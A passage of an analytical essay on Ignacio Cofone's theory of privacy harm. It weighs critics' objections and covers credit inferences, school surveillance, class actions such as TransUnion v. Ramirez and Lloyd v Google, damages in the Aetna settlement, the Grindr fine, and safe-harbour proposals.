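Inferences benefit some people, so it is risky to treat inference as harmful in itself. In the Balkinization symposium, Nikita Aggarwal, who studies the regulation of consumer finance, notes that 49 million Americans have credit files with missing or insufficient data, which makes it hard for them to borrow on good terms. If lenders could use other data, some of these people would get better offers, and credit can help people buy a home or pay for an education. Aggarwal reads Cofone as saying that inferences are intrinsically harmful because they reduce the autonomy of the people they are about. To protect a borrower's autonomy, a law based on that view would deny her a loan that would increase it. Aggarwal wants regulators to focus on harmful uses of data.

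Cofone answers Aggarwal's reading by arguing that not every privacy loss is a harm. A lender who learns enough about a careful borrower to offer a fair loan has reduced her privacy without exploiting her. Their positions are closer than they first appear, since Cofone also wants to hold companies responsible for the consequences of their data practices rather than for the practices themselves.

But the reply does not settle harder cases. A model that rates some borrowers as safer than their limited credit histories suggested will rate others as riskier. Suppose a lender's new model improves the offer for seven applicants in ten and worsens it for three, and the lender profits from all ten. Whether the lender has exploited the three depends on what "disregard" means. If it means failing to look for harm and reduce it, a careful lender has exploited nobody. If it also covers going ahead knowing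 that some people will lose, almost every lender exploits someone. Cofone is right that separating loss from harm helps to identify such trade-offs, but the distinction does not tell a court how to resolve them.

### Schools and other bodies that seek no profit

Zeide asks which social value should prevail when safety conflicts with the freedom to explore ideas, which is one of the things privacy is meant to protect. Schools often monitor what pupils read, write and do online to prevent self-harm and violence. But a pupil who knows the school is watching may stop looking up questions about sexuality or politics.

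Cofone defends his flexible standard by arguing that courts already consult social norms to decide whether conduct was "reasonable" or "highly offensive". Zeide thinks he is asking for more, because judges would have to choose between legitimate and contested values as well as apply the law to particular facts. Cofone accepts this in his reply, and adds that civil liability gives courts some power, which could have significant drawbacks in some political settings. But his reply doesn't rank the values, and a school that wanted to know whether its software was lawful would learn little from it.

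Schools also show a gap in Cofone's definition of privacy harm, which requires private gain. Zeide (2026), in *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, extends the objection to health care, where institutions may also watch people to protect them. A more serious case would be a welfare agency whose software wrongly marks families as fraudsters, which may ruin lives even if the agency gains nothing. Cofone could point to the consequential harms, but under his definition there would be no privacy harm.

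His wording in the reply is a little broader, since "self-serving ends" include more than profit. That covers Tyler Clementi's roommate, who wanted amusement, but not a school that sincerely wants to keep its pupils alive. A company that sold the school its monitoring software would meet the test of private gain, so it might be liable while the school that chose to use the software was not.

The limit is partly deliberate, because Cofone's book is about the private sector. His submission on Canada's Privacy Act shows that he does not think public bodies should escape responsibility. He could extend his definition to them by dropping the requirement of private gain and asking only whether a privacy loss was unjustified. Judges would then need a much fuller account of what justifies a privacy loss, including how much surveillance a school may use to prevent a suicide.

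## From collective harm to duties on companies: liability, class actions and regulation

Cofone aims his remedies mainly at companies and combines two kinds of legal duty. Ex ante duties, which include prohibitions, design rules and audits, apply before harm occurs. Ex post duties require companies to pay compensation after harm occurs, preferably to many people at once.

### Rules that apply before any harm

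Kaminski lists three tests that Cofone sets for mandatory rules. The rules cannot depend on user consent, they should address risks to a whole population and not just to one person, and they must limit what companies do with data instead of only prescribing a procedure. An impact assessment that a company can complete and then ignore would fail the last test. A rule that passes all three creates a systemic duty, which a company owes regardless of what any individual agreed to.

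The most direct rule of this kind is a ban on a high-risk practice, such as using facial recognition to detect emotions. For less clear cases, Cofone prefers broad standards, which can adapt as technology changes. One such standard, data minimisation, requires a company to compare ways of reaching its goal and choose the one that needs the least data. A weather app, for example, could use a town's name instead of a user's exact location. Another, privacy by design, requires a company to plan for privacy while developing a product. Cofone also proposes audits, which could find racial bias in a facial recognition system before anyone relies on it. He suggests that breaching either standard could make a company liable for harms that regulators could not anticipate.

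### Why rules are not enough

Cofone (2024), in *Harm and Power in the Information Economy*, argues that legislators, like individuals, cannot foresee every harm. Most privacy harms depend on what a company infers and how it later uses the inference, so few come from a practice that a legislature could simply ban. He therefore compares companies to careless drivers, who are liable even if they obeyed the traffic rules.

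In *The Privacy Fallacy*, Cofone also likens data companies to firms that pollute the atmosphere, because both cause real harm that is hard to see. According to Zeide, he draws on environmental and product liability law to argue for strict liability for consequential harm, under which a company would pay even if it had been careful. The company controls how likely the harm is and how bad it could be, while the people affected can do little to avoid it.

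The two comparisons support different rules, since a driver is liable only for carelessness. The environmental comparison also raises a difficulty for tort law. In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) argues that tort suits largely failed to control industrial pollution and will fail against data companies too. He proposes using the tools of environmental law instead, including limits on production, a tax like a carbon tax, and liability for emissions. One likely obstacle to tort suits is proving causation. Just as someone with asthma can rarely show which factory's smoke caused it, someone refused a loan may be unable to show which broker's data was responsible. Cofone's ex ante rules reduce this problem because a regulator can enforce them without tracing an injury to its source.

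Cofone would let people sue for privacy harm itself, without proving any further loss. Pasquale (2024), in *Valuing Privacy Harms while Structuring Data Governance*, sets out the legal routes in Cofone's book: breach of a privacy statute, breach of data security law, and tort. Cofone wants legislatures to give people a broad right to sue for themselves (a private right of action) and to prevent companies from removing it through their terms of service.

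### Why the claims need to be collective

Few people will sue alone over a small loss. Cofone's *Certifying Privacy Class Actions* (2023) notes that even a wilful breach of the main US credit reporting statute entitles a victim to statutory damages of only $100 to $1,000. Lawyers usually cost more than that. People who do sue often end up in small claims courts, which set no precedents, so the law barely develops. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and the lawyers usually take their fee from any money recovered.

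An American court will certify a class, allowing its members to sue as a group, only if they have important questions in common. The effects of a data breach can make victims look too different. One suffers identity theft, another spends hours changing passwords, and most notice nothing. Cofone would have courts look at the privacy loss that came before these effects. In *Frank v. Gaos*, for example, users complained that Google had passed their search terms to the websites they clicked on. They all lost privacy to those websites through the same practice, whatever happened next.

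Cofone thinks a shared loss of privacy should be enough to certify a class where the law requires no proof of harm. In federal courts, which require concrete harm, he thinks judges should presume that people who shared a loss of privacy also shared a privacy harm. Members who suffered more harm could form a subclass or claim for the additional harm individually.

The Supreme Court took a much narrower view of harm in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or other security threats. Sergio Ramirez found out when the alert stopped him from buying a car, and sued on behalf of 8,185 people. According to National Review, a jury awarded the class more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

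The Supreme Court then held that 6,332 of them, or 77 percent, had no standing, or right to bring the claim in federal court. Both sides had agreed before the trial that TransUnion gave only the other 1,853 people's misleading reports to third parties during the relevant period, according to the law firm Orrick (2021). The Court accepted that a false report could injure someone once a third party received it. The 6,332 faced only a risk of future harm, and the Court found no evidence that the risk had materialised (quoted in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, 2021).

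Cofone makes the strong objection that this leaves victims with no good time to sue. If they sue before a lender refuses them, they have no concrete harm. If they wait, they may be unable to prove years later that the alert caused the refusal. His claim that all 8,185 people lost privacy is weaker, because the alerts were false and his account of privacy loss deals poorly with false inferences. He argues more convincingly that being labeled a terrorist by such a powerful company is a harm in itself. That argument depends on the false label, not on any loss of privacy.

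The UK Supreme Court rejected a different kind of group claim the same year, in *Lloyd v Google*. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked them through Apple's Safari browser. He sought the same payment for each user and suggested £750, or about £3 billion in total. According to the IADC, an association of defence lawyers, the court held that people could recover under the data protection statute only if they proved damage. Distress counted as damage, as did financial loss, but distress varies from person to person, and Lloyd had tried to avoid proving it for each user.

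Cofone's approach would have helped Lloyd more than a simple right to claim for distress. A court would ask once how much distress the tracking would have caused a reasonable person, and apply the answer to everyone. It would still need evidence of what Google did to each user, since someone tracked for a day lost less than someone tracked for months. Subclasses could account for some of that variation.

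Easier class actions could lead lawyers to bring trivial cases to collect fees or force a settlement. Cofone suggests capping damages for intangible harm, but not for proven financial or physical harm. Plaintiffs who bring frivolous claims could also have to pay the company's legal costs. Caps make the scheme more practical, but the size of an award then depends less on any theory of privacy harm.

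### What a privacy harm is worth

Pasquale considers the problem of valuation using a case involving the US insurer Aetna. The company sent letters about an earlier privacy violation in envelopes whose clear windows let others see that the recipients had been taking HIV drugs. Aetna settled for $17 million. Shared equally among about 12,000 people, this would have been roughly $1,400 each, before legal costs.

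The settlement instead had two tiers. It reserved at least $12 million for payments of $500 or more to everyone who might have received a letter, and it let people who suffered additional financial or emotional harm claim up to $20,000 from a fund. Pasquale finds this sensible for people whose letters nobody noticed but inadequate for the worst cases. If one person in a thousand, or about twelve people, lost a job or a family because of the letter, and each loss was worth $1 million, they alone would be owed about $12 million.

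The two tiers fit Cofone's distinction between privacy harm and consequential harm quite well. Pasquale thinks that when a recipient suffered no effects, the basic payment may serve only to deter misconduct. Cofone could call it compensation for the exposure itself. However, a careless choice of envelope is an awkward example of informational exploitation because Aetna gained little or nothing from it.

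Cofone offers two ways to set damages. The first treats privacy harm as an injury to dignity, for which courts in continental Europe already award damages. He reports that the European Court of Human Rights awarded an average of €16,000 per person for non-financial harm in about two-thirds of the cases where it found a privacy violation. The second, which he thinks suits most common law countries, bases damages on the distress a reasonable person would have felt. Some courts have awarded as much as $100,000 for distress in cases unrelated to privacy.

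Both methods avoid asking how each victim felt, but they produce enormous totals for a group as large as Aetna's.

| Amount for each person | Total for 11,875 people |
|---|---|
| $500, the settlement's minimum payment | $5.9 million |
| $1,000, the top of the US credit reporting range | $11.9 million |
| €16,000, the average human rights award | €190 million |
| $100,000, a high award for distress | $1.19 billion |

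The European awards were also against states, usually for wrongs to a few people. Cofone's methods answer the claim that courts have no way to put a figure on intangible harm, but they do not show what figure is right when thousands of people suffer the same harm. A judge could start from €16,000 and reduce it for a less serious intrusion, but for a very large class the statutory cap would probably determine the award.

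### Fines alongside damages

Regulators' fines avoid this problem because they do not have to match anyone's loss. Cofone wants fines and private claims to operate in parallel. His book uses the example of Grindr, a dating app that shared users' personal information, including sexual orientation and HIV status, with other companies.

Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner in December 2021, according to PPC Land's *Norwegian DPA proposes record 10 million fine against Grindr*. That is about €5.5 million, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025). An appeal court upheld the fine in October 2025. Pasquale gives the fine as €9.6 million, which is roughly the amount the authority proposed in January 2021.

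A fine like this punishes the company but does not compensate its users. In *Privacy as Corporate Accountability* (Cofone 2023), damages depend on the harm to the victim, not on how badly the company behaved, so they would not just repeat the fine. A user whose employer learned her HIV status could recover more than one whose data nobody used, even though Grindr treated both the same way.

Pasquale asks how courts and regulators should coordinate, especially when a court orders a company to change its practices. He suggests that judges consult the regulator's existing requirements, and that a regulator reconsider its rules if a court demands more. Cofone accepts that they need to coordinate but does not specify whether the court or the regulator should prevail if they disagree.

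### Whether liability can change what companies do

Bietti (2024), in *Can Private Law Protect Privacy in Today's Economy?*, doubts that lawsuits can protect privacy. They are slow and expensive, and the most vulnerable victims are often the least able to bring them. Judges may also struggle to decide what data minimisation requires of a company whose systems they cannot inspect. Bietti would rely more on an expert regulator with strong powers to investigate.

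Class actions reduce the cost to each victim. Regulators can be slow too. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained about Grindr in January 2020, almost six years before the appeal court's ruling. But Bietti's main objection would apply even if courts were fast and cheap, because Google could compensate people for tracking them and carry on doing it. Bietti accepts that the best reply is deterrence, since repeated liability might eventually make tracking unprofitable.

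Whether liability deters a company depends on the amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $30 from tracking each user, a court would value the harm at $100, and users win compensation one time in five. The company expects to pay $20 per user, so it keeps tracking. Because Cofone bases damages on the victim's harm and not on the company's profit, a company could continue a sufficiently profitable practice under his liability regime. Stopping it would take a ban or a larger fine. Cofone accepts in his reply to Bietti that ex ante rules are essential in high-risk areas such as automated hiring, which makes his position stronger than one that relies on lawsuits alone.

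Zeide identifies harms that may never be compensated. If software stops showing a woman advertisements for well-paid jobs, she does not know what she missed and has no reason to look for a lawyer. A class action does not solve this, because someone has to notice the pattern before anyone can represent the class. An auditor could detect it by comparing who sees which advertisements. Even then, a court would struggle to determine which women would have applied and been hired. The audits Cofone proposes are therefore more useful for these harms than the damages he proposes.

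Solow-Niederman objects that deciding what to ban is a political choice, an objection that matters more when regulation relies more on ex ante rules. Data minimisation, for example, restricts companies even when they think a use of data would be innovative or lucrative. Politicians from different parties can agree on notices and access rights partly because these do not settle such conflicts. They may not agree on whether children need privacy from their parents.

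Cofone agrees that substantive protection requires choices about values. He hopes that treating privacy as a foundation of autonomy, intimacy and democracy will guide those choices and perhaps bridge some political divides. That seems optimistic, since people can share all these values and still disagree about whether a parent may read a teenager's messages. But allowing a practice is also a political choice, so such disagreement is not a reason to leave the law as it is. It will probably make Cofone's bans harder to pass than the consent rules he criticises, though.

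Even a good rule needs an institution willing to enforce it. Kaminski points out that the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted data protection law expansively because it treats data protection as a fundamental right. This has given real force to rules that look procedural. Cofone prefers the EU's AI Act in some respects because it bans certain practices and imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. Kaminski replies that the Act gives people no private right of action and leaves much of the detail for high-risk systems to standards organisations instead of lawmakers.

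This remains a serious gap for anyone who wants companies held liable. To claim damages over an AI system, people must use other laws, such as the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, then withdrew it in 2025. Cofone considers the AI Act's definition of high risk too narrow, though he thinks the Act leaves room to hold companies responsible for harm even when they have followed the rules.

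### Safe harbours for data use

Bambauer (2024), in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, also rejects consent as the basis of privacy law and prefers a tort approach, but draws different conclusions from it. Bambauer would divide data practices into three groups. Some would always be unlawful, such as using data to facilitate fraud or inferring a job applicant's religion to influence hiring. Others would fall within safe harbours, where companies could use data without permission or fear of a privacy lawsuit. Courts and regulators would judge the remaining practices by their costs and benefits.

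The proposed safe harbours are broad, covering fraud detection, statistical research, targeted advertising and "matching", in which a lender uses outside data to assess a loan applicant. Bambauer cites a study of mortgages in the San Francisco Bay Area, where applicants in counties with stronger privacy defaults paid higher interest rates and defaulted more often, even after the researchers controlled for other differences. Bambauer thinks the benefits of using data are easy to overlook because they often come as lower costs and fewer mistakes.

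Cofone thinks a company that stays within the rules should still be open to liability. Bambauer would protect it with safe harbours, because companies might otherwise abandon useful services for fear of lawsuits.

Bambauer would generally protect the lender whose new model gives seven applicants better offers and three worse ones, since its purpose is legitimate and more people gain than lose. This approach gives the lender a clear answer, while Cofone's test of exploitation does not. But it leaves the three applicants without a privacy claim even if the lender could have cheaply reduced the harm to them. The mortgage study supports using more data in lending, but an average benefit cannot show that a lender treated every borrower acceptably.

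In the United States, the disagreement is also constitutional. Bambauer argues that the First Amendment fully protects the use of personal data to target messages, including marketing. If Cofone persuaded a legislature to ban targeted advertising, courts that agreed with Bambauer could strike down the ban. Liability for proven discrimination or fraud would be easier to defend because it penalises a specific harm rather than the use of information in general.
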